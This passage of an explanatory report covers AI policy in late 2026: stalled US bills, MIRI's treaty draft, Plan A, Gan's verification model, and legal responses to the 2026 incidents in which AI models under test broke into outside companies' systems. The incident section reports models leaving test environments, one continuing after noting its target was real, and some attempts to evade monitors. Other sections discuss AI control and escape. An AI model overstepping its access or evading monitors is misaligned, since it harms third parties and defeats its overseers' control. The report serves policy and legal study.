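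The Senate was no further along, with three bills in September and no timetable for a vote on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing leaders to hold a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee in charge, had cancelled a drafting session before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. His negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

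Preemption probably hurt the bills' chances most, because it divided the people who wanted a federal law. Bills that overrode state laws lost the support of many Democrats and safety groups, while few Republicans have backed bills that leave state laws in place. The White House put little pressure on Congress to pass a law. At the United Nations in September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race with China.

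Every pending bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. That gives the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, one month to pass. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. Trump could still veto the bills, and overriding a veto would take two thirds of both chambers. Only one of the three main bills, SAFE, has support from both parties, and it has one Republican sponsor.

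## A treaty to halt or slow development: MIRI's draft and Plan A

A law passed in Washington or Sacramento leaves Chinese developers free to continue, so some researchers have drafted agreements between countries. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose staff fear that superintelligence built with today's methods would wipe out humanity. In November 2025 they published a complete draft treaty that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. Plan A, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, would have the United States and China keep developing AI at a controlled pace and pause just short of superintelligence.

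### MIRI's limits on training and chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
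| Above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Illegal |

The ban in MIRI's draft starts at a tenth of the EU's training-compute threshold for systemic risk. Training GPT-3 would have needed approval, and training DeepSeek's V3 would have been illegal. Companies could keep selling access to the models they already had. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous.

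The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the draft presumes that any unauthorized training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. This rule is easier to apply than the definition in the Sanders-Casar bill because inspectors only have to count the operations used in training.

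To enforce these limits, governments have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and put it under inspection. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed on low-precision numbers perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so the time to reach the first limit is

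10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds,

or about a week. Reaching 10^24 would take two years. A hidden cluster of this size could therefore train small models but would struggle to train an illegal one. The authors expect intelligence agencies to find data centers with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 may be very difficult.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center. There they could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun samples of the declared work. Slow cables between chips would make training harder, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors couldn't tell what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

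Better methods would soon make these limits too loose. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, then in four years the 16-chip cluster could do in nine days what now takes it two years. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also ban work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across scattered sites. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

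### Inspections, sanctions and air strikes

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. It could amend the text without a vote of the other members. A technical body would run the inspections. If waiting would be dangerous, its director-general could tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, which would be much faster than amending a statute.

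A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. If it found a breach, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data center, even in a country that had never signed. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

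The inspection rule is seriously flawed because the council must approve each inspection by consensus. China or the United States could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its own spies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as a model, a suspected country has no right to refuse an inspection demanded by another member, although no member has ever demanded one.

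The threat of force has a similar weakness. The cited precedents are the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Bombing a Chinese or American data center could start a nuclear war, so the more believable threat between China and the United States is that if one cheated, the other would resume its own development.

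### How could anyone detect banned research?

Illegal AI research can be harder to detect than an illegal training run because it can begin with far fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers could have worked out about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

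He catalogs 28 ways to detect or prevent banned research. Many of them rely on the fact that training methods that work in small experiments often fail at larger scale. If a team invents a promising method on eight chips, it still has to test the method on hundreds or thousands of chips, which are in inspected data centers. Before the test, the data center's operator must submit the training code to an automated reviewer, which compares it with known methods and alerts an inspector to the new one. To avoid this check, the team would need a secret data center.

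Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary espionage the most effective tools for detecting secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, with asylum for the informant's family. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview or watch many of them. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut total effort to 1 to 10% of its previous level, mainly because most researchers and investors obey the law. He stresses that this is speculative.

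Known developers are easier to check. Auditors could work full time in the developers' offices, as federal inspectors have at American nuclear plants since 1978. An AI could review all of a developer's code and show a person only what looked suspicious. Five or more employees from different divisions of the company could also sign regular statements that no banned research was under way.

These methods get weaker as AI takes over research. A secret project staffed by AI needs little more than chips and a copy of a capable model, so fewer people are in a position to blow the whistle. Inspectors would then have to watch what existing models were doing, as well as any new training. MIRI's draft concentrates on training because, in the summer of 2025, its authors didn't think existing models could contribute much to research. METR's estimate of how much AI now speeds up work at Anthropic suggests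 this has changed. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore need more intrusive inspections than one signed in 2025.

### Plan A: pause later, then restart

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a story that runs to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, a member of the group, who wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

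In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. They take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centers that both can audit. Companies keep training better models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. Development pauses in 2035 at the level of top human experts. Those AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centers until development resumes in 2040.

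| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Where development stops | Slightly below the frontier of 2025 | At the level of top human experts |
| Research on better methods | Illegal if it advances general AI | Legal but open for all to see |
| Chips | The council may cap production | Production continues to grow |
| Who works on alignment | People, with AI about as capable as in 2025 | Very large numbers of expert-level AIs |
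| When it ends | When the problem is solved, perhaps after decades | Around 2040 |

Plan A goes faster because its planners think a longer halt would fail. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains that treaties collapse, that chips and methods improve until a university could train a dangerous model, and that some chips would stay hidden. The planners expect to trace 98.5% of all chips, and calculate that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in Parrack's estimates, 1.5% of the compute gives about 12% of the speed. A year of full-speed work would then take about eight years, so the planners' figure is at least plausible.

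Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A as a ban on runaway intelligence explosions that still allows extremely fast economic growth. This makes it easier to win support for the plan than for a decades-long halt, but the plan depends on people safely controlling AIs as capable as the best human experts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the data centers would have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from rival companies would watch for trouble. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work. They argue that an AI weak enough to control may be unable to solve alignment, and that one that could solve it may be too dangerous to use.

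Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that if the deal collapsed, the two countries would race much faster than if they had never made one, because both would have far more chips and better AI. If extinction is 99% likely without a deal, the faster race adds little risk, but if extinction is only 10% likely, it could add a lot. To address this, Plan A would put the new data centers where the rival could seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that each country would destroy its own chips if the deal ended. Placing a country's most valuable machines within reach of its rival's army is probably the hardest part of the plan to get governments to accept.

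In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, readers also argued about how open research should be. One wanted to limit advanced research to people with security clearances, because a published method might let anyone build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another replied that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it in secret. Both concerns seem right, which strengthens MIRI's case for stopping that research altogether.

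Plan A's timeline also quickly became outdated. Its deal comes in 2029, but by November 2026 the same forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

### Gan's clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two rivals could maintain a pause if each expected the other to cheat when cheating was advantageous. Gan took some of the inputs from the AI Futures Project and assumed the rest, so the paper's dates are illustrations, not forecasts.

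The leader starts six months ahead. If it halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it gets 81% of its progress from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. In a simplified version of the model, where the follower's own research has a constant speed, the catch-up time in months is

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ,

where u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. With u = 3.9 and δ = 0.132, T is 12.

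Now suppose both countries pause. The capability gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. A follower that cheats at month 24 has 16 times the compute it had at the start, so its research goes four times as fast. It catches up in 5.74 months. This is the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the breach and restart.

A government deciding whether to cheat considers three possible results. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of AI at 4, and expects half of that control if both advance or both pause. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

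- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- One cheats and the other finds out too late: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

If one side cheats and the other catches it in time, the cheater gets only 1.0, the same as in a race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%. As the window for catching a cheater shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance that high.

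| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Slowest average detection time that still deters (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31.3 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 26.8 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 18.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15.0 |

Faster detection costs more, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause. In the example, the most they will pay buys an average detection time of 18 months. That is just enough when the window is 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. After that, the pause is no longer worth its cost to either country. Other assumptions move the date a long way:

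| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Both do the same amount of safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

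Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. Gan lowers the risk during a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%, so each country has more to lose by cheating and will pay more for inspectors.

The main example probably overstates how long China would be deterred. The follower in that example does its own research at only 13% of the leader's speed, which by the square-root rule corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. The United States has about nine times China's compute, so the same rule would put China's own research at a third of American speed. For followers of about that strength, Gan finds that cooperation ends between month 2.5 and month 8. Deterrence is also a low standard, since a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. A government that would tolerate only a 10% chance of cheating succeeding would need inspectors who, from the first day, could find a breach in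 about five months on average. That is more than three times as fast as either country will pay for.

Other assumptions make Gan's estimate of the available time too short. Gan assumes the follower can secretly use its whole research program, but under either treaty nearly all of its chips would be in inspected data centers. Gan also treats falling behind as a decisive loss, though in the same model a leader that missed the breach and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still finish first.

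The window shrinks in every variation Gan tried, because compute keeps growing. MIRI's council could slow that growth by capping chip production, but under Plan A, data center construction would continue through a five-year pause. A country that wants a long pause should therefore negotiate for a limit on new chips as well as inspections.

### If one country slows alone

In this model, a leader can reduce the risk surprisingly far by pausing alone. If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the chance falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% when both pause for a year. But a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead. A joint pause can continue, and after 24 months the chance is about 7%.

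These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, and the other country goes on to reach the same level, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, and the two-year joint pause leaves it at 79%. A unilateral pause therefore looks good only if you expect the winner to be able to stop everyone else.

The type of domestic rule matters too. With a rival racing, a deployment lag raises the global risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most near the end, when AI is very dangerous and the follower can catch up. Fixing research at 5% of compute and safety at 25% throughout lowers the risk to 41%. For a state bill like SB 27, this favors fixing compute shares over requiring a deployment lag.

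### What earlier agreements suggest

Nuclear arms control shows that enemies can accept inspections, but usually slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing START, which cut their long-range nuclear weapons, in 1991, and it took effect in 1994. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues accept that an AI treaty could not survive even one such failure, because a single superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone.

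Arms treaties also end. START and its successor lasted until 2026, though Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, as Astral Codex Ten notes. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles lasted until the United States left in 2019. The United States left the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear program after less than three years. Plan A needs its deal to last 11 years, from 2029 to 2040. The 1987 treaty lasted at least that long, as did START and its successor together, but MIRI's halt might have to last longer than they did.

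The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more encouraging case. Chemists gave the first warning in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. But the harm was measurable, and manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals. A country that gives up superintelligence has no substitute that would bring the same wealth or military power.

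Societies have also declined to develop some technologies. In 1974 biologists paused certain experiments on combining DNA from different organisms, and a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the next year. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before the weapons were widely used. Both decisions required relatively little sacrifice. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, required more but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran a huge weapons program for years afterwards, which is the best historical argument for MIRI's insistence on verification.

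### Can fear make leaders cooperate?

The history of nuclear testing gives some support to Shulman and Armstrong's hope that the danger itself would make leaders cooperate. Years of talks on a test ban had failed before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In July 1963, negotiators finished a partial ban in less than two weeks by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to detect. The ban was in force by October.

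Gan's model supports the hope only in part, because fear helps most when a race looks very dangerous but still survivable. Greater danger makes a pause more valuable, but it also weakens each country's threat to race if the other cheats. If a race is 80% likely to end in catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating would rather stay paused than race too, so the threat doesn't deter the rival. It becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less deadly, and cooperation then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk is 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause is worth so little that cooperation ends within days at the usual monitoring cost.

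Leaders also respond to the danger they perceive, which may differ from the actual danger. MIRI concedes that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. If one leader expects catastrophe and the other expects victory, only the first will hold back because of the danger.

### Secret projects and state power

A treaty could be worse than none if it stopped honest countries but missed a dishonest one. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and ending the agreement. Supporters of Plan A reply that every frontier company already runs a project its rivals can't inspect, so even imperfect monitoring would be an improvement. That is a good answer as long as hidden projects are much slower than open ones, but it fails if somebody discovers a method that needs very few chips.

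Other critics fear the monitoring. Governments would track researchers, question them, read their code and forbid some publications. Scher acknowledges that officials could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and recommends automated checks that reveal as little as possible. The treaty's drafters answer that the present course is worse for freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They add that the US government already inspects nuclear sites and restricts nuclear research.

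Their comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon. To someone who thinks it is 30 years away, the surveillance would start decades before the benefit. Tracking chips without watching researchers would be less intrusive, but better methods would make it ineffective within a few years. Almost every other country would also have reason to object to the council, since two governments could rewrite rules that bind all the others.

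### What the United States and China have agreed

By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted a treaty limit on training, chips or AI research. Their clearest joint commitment on AI dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment does not include inspections. Officials had first held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint statement. In talks in July 2026, they were still arguing over whether Chinese companies could copy American models.

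The United Nations has done more to organize discussion of AI than to set limits on its development. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scheduled the first one for Geneva in July 2026. It also created a panel of 40 scientists that can assess AI and publish evidence but can't inspect data centers.

MIRI also describes a gradual route. It begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, followed by secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The 2024 statement covers a small part of the first stage. If negotiators started now and moved as fast as the Montreal Protocol did after the discovery of the ozone hole, they would sign a treaty in the spring of 2029 and bring it into force in the summer of 2030. At START's pace, they would sign at the end of 2035. Only the pace of the 1963 nuclear test ban,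 which took a year from crisis to binding treaty, would put one in force by the end of 2027. Unlike an AI treaty, the test ban didn't require finding hidden chips.

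## When an AI has already broken the law: the 2026 break-ins

Treaties and statutes are meant to prevent harm, but courts can also decide afterwards who must pay for the damage or go to prison. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. A person who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime. These cases are the closest existing evidence of what law can do once an AI has acted. By early December they had led to subpoenas and lawsuits, but no authority had announced a fine or a criminal charge.

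### How the break-ins came to light

The break-ins happened during security tests, in which a model tries to break into a practice network so that its developer can learn how dangerous the model is. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment on July 9 and entered Hugging Face's systems two days later. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, says the models took about 17,000 actions in under two days. According to the legal news site Above the Law, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and contacted law enforcement before it knew whose software was responsible. Hugging Face told the public on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on July 21.

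That announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It began the search on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day had found three more break-ins, the earliest from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two victims it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. In the most serious case, the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data.

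The search had also missed a break-in from January, which Anthropic found only in August, while collecting records for METR to review. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta and Google then confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

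There may be many more cases. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behavior. Most were not known to have harmed anyone, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehavior. But OpenAI's agents had also breached an Australian government website.

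Hugging Face went public within five days of the intrusion. Anthropic took about three months to discover its April break-in and about seven to discover the one from January, though the evidence for both was in its own records. Authorities therefore depended heavily on developers to report themselves. But developers have a reason not to search their records carefully, because a search produces evidence for anyone who wants to sue them, and without one they may escape both the embarrassment and the lawsuit. Even a very short reporting deadline does little until someone has searched the records.

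### Whose intent counts?

The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information. Criminal law usually considers intent to decide who deserves blame, and Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* notes that American courts generally require some personal blameworthiness before they allow criminal punishment. A company's guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". OpenAI's employees set up the test, but the company says none of them directed the models to enter Hugging Face.

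Prosecutors cannot charge the models either, because the law does not recognize a model as a person. A conviction would achieve little anyway, since deleting one copy of a model leaves the others. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) calls AI agents "de facto" subjects of law, meaning that their behavior either complies with the law or breaks it, whether or not anyone can hold them liable.

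The models wrote out their reasoning, which provides unusually plentiful evidence of what they thought they were doing. In all four test runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually noted that the system was real but kept going. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A third model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real. If three human testers had written these notes, a jury would probably treat each tester very differently, but the statute gives a court no way to make those distinctions when the notes come from software.

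Cohen and colleagues suggest how prosecutors could charge the developer. One clause of the act covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it could be reckless to run a model with strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards on a network connected to the outside. They cite *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 ruling that upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers without further direction from him.

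This theory has a serious weakness, because recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Morris meant his program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI meant its models to stay inside the test. A case against Anthropic would be weaker still, since the company did not know its tests were connected to the internet. The precedent would work much better against a developer that knew a model was getting out and let it continue. No court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI causes an intrusion.

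In June 2026 an executive order told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but an order can't remove an element of the crime, such as intent. British law may have a similar gap. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that Britain's Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990 and raises the possibility of a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm. This would largely solve the problem of intent, because the crime would be a person's decision to release the system.

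Kolt notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both refer to a model engaging in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. This comparison lets a legislature name the behavior it fears without declaring that a model has a guilty mind. But the two laws treat such conduct as a risk the developer has to manage, and they do not make the developer guilty of theft when its model steals.

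### Suing the developer

A civil claim for negligence avoids most of the difficulty over intent. The victim has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and so caused damage, but not that anyone meant harm. The standard of proof is also lower than in a criminal trial.

Anthropic's own account would help such a plaintiff, because it lists precautions that could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs as they ran. Anthropic also says that Irregular, the contractor whose test environments the models were using, could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, so a victim might sue both companies. A plaintiff suing OpenAI could point to the decision to reduce the safeguards. Every developer has now heard about these incidents, so a company that repeats the mistake in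 2027 will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

A negligence claim may be weakest on the kind of damage. Courts in many American states are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, and the victim of a break-in may lose mostly staff time. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for such losses, but only if they first prove a violation of the act, which again raises the question of whether the access was intentional.

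Product liability is a less natural fit. It can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Plaintiffs are already trying it against OpenAI in twelve coordinated cases in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT caused users psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). But OpenAI offered ChatGPT to the public, while the test that harmed Hugging Face involved an unreleased model. A court might decide that product liability doesn't extend to something no customer could use.

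A California law that Governor Newsom signed in 2025 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to a state Assembly analysis. A plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim, but the law removes the most obvious excuse just as AI systems are becoming more independent.

### 128 days

Authorities and private plaintiffs moved at the following pace after OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face on July 11.

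| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 5 |
| July 21 | OpenAI identifies its models as the cause | 10 |
| September 28 | Florida's attorney general asks a court to stop OpenAI from developing its technology further for now | 79 |
| September 29 | A nonprofit law group sues OpenAI | 80 |
| October 14 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | 95 |
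| October 26 | The FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives | 107 |
| November 16 | California's attorney general sues OpenAI | 128 |

Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the FTC's investigation was already under way when OpenAI made its disclosure in July. The break-ins therefore did not cause the inquiry, although they became a large part of it. An agency without an open investigation would probably have needed more than 95 days.

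*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages. The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials are relevant because the FTC polices unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company later violates it. The inquiry may still have some force, since Anthropic warned that it could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

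The nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law. It was not the victim of the hack, but it claims that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. It alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). This is meant to address the problem of intent, because courts often treat willful blindness, or deliberately avoiding finding out, as equivalent to knowledge. The group wants an injunction against further unauthorized access. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

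Bonta, California's attorney general, blames the hack on OpenAI's lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that the company tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". If Bonta sought penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, the limit would be $2,500 for each violation. Even if a court counted all 17,000 actions as separate violations, the total would be $42.5 million, about a day and a half of spending for a company that spends $10 billion a year.

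The White House reacted faster than Europe's AI Office, which in early December was still examining the companies' answers about the break-ins. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department about its test model's 20 visa applications, one from May and the rest from August. The Super Intelligence Force issued its reporting instruction to AI companies the next day, though Anthropic's report had come about five months after the first application. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point out that the officials called reporting "not optional" but named no penalty.

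OpenAI took the most restrictive step that summer and autumn. Mills reports that by September 26 it had paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Two days later, Florida asked a court to halt the company's development work. Fear of lawsuits and regulators may well have contributed to the pause, but so may bad publicity and alarm within the company, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each mattered.

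### Conditions for punishing after the fact

The law's slowness in 2026 did little damage because the intrusions had ended and their effects were limited. Courts and agencies also had companies they could find, question and, in principle, fine. A superintelligence would change these conditions, and how much would depend on whether anyone controlled it.

| What the law relied on | In the 2026 break-ins | If a superintelligence acted for itself | If people still controlled it |
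|---|---|---|---|
| Someone could trace the act | Usually, from the developer's records | Doubtful, since it could hide or alter the records | Yes, if the people in control kept honest records |
| Someone could be made to answer for it | The developer | Perhaps the developer, but not the AI | The company or government giving the orders |
| Someone could stop the system | Yes | No | Yes |
| The victims could recover | Apparently | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |

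Tracing is probably the condition most at risk. Anthropic found no evidence that the models in its first three cases were pursuing goals of their own, and investigators could see what had happened from the models' written reasoning. Even so, two victims noticed nothing. Some of the wider incidents Mills describes already involved attempts to evade monitors, and a superintelligence would presumably be much better at this.

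If humans kept control of a superintelligence, they could still stop it and identify who was responsible, but the harm could be large. A person could order it to do something that no later court ruling could undo, such as releasing a deadly virus. If a government gave the order, its own courts might be unable or unwilling to punish it.

Punishment after a disaster also helps prevent one, because a developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to be careful. This incentive could apply even to an AI that later escaped all control, since the developer would make the important decisions before it escaped. But the developer must expect that, after the disaster, courts will still function and the company will still be able to pay. If the disaster would destroy both the courts and the company, the threat of a lawsuit adds no incentive beyond the developer's own wish to survive.

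## Teaching AI to obey the law: proposals for law-following AI

Most drivers stop at a red light even when the road is empty and nobody is watching, so fear of punishment can't be the only reason people obey the law. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt divides theories of obedience into those that stress sanctions and those that stress attitudes. In the first group, the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin described laws as commands backed by threats, and the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised people trying to understand the law to view it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences for himself. In the second, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that many people take an "internal point of view", using the law as a standard for judging their own conduct and other people's. They may do this out of habit, or because they think the lawmakers had the right to make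 the rule.

People also depend on one another, so a shop that cheats its suppliers soon has nothing to sell, even if no one takes it to court.

### What could bind a superintelligence?

Sanctions look like the weakest way to make AI obey the law. A state could punish an AI by disabling it, confiscating its assets or altering it, but Kolt sees three problems. Developers may not want to build in penalties that would cost them money. People may be unable to disable a system that is more capable than they are. And the threat of punishment may not deter an AI whose motives differ greatly from a person's or a company's. Veitch (2025) goes further in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, arguing that sanctions do not work on autonomous AI at all and that its behavior is therefore neither legal nor illegal.

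That seems too strong. Researchers already classify AI agents' actions as lawful or unlawful. An AI with a goal also can't achieve it if someone switches it off, so a believable threat to do so might influence it. But the threat would also give the AI a reason to get out of reach of whoever made the threat.

AI's dependence on people would probably last a little longer. An early superintelligence would need people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines, though this need would fade as robots improved. It might not need their informed consent, since AI agents can already hire people for errands through websites.

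People acquire the habit of obeying the law, and a sense that it is legitimate, while growing up. Developers might be able to instill something similar in an AI during training, while it is still weak enough to correct.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: only earlier laws can help

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI don't believe anyone knows how to teach AI to obey the law. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, without choosing what it ends up wanting. A superintelligence made this way would probably want things that leave no place for people, and it could defeat anyone who tried to stop it. Courts and police could not enforce the law against it, and it would plan around any statute telling it to obey. On this view, a law is useful only if it constrains people before the system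 exists.

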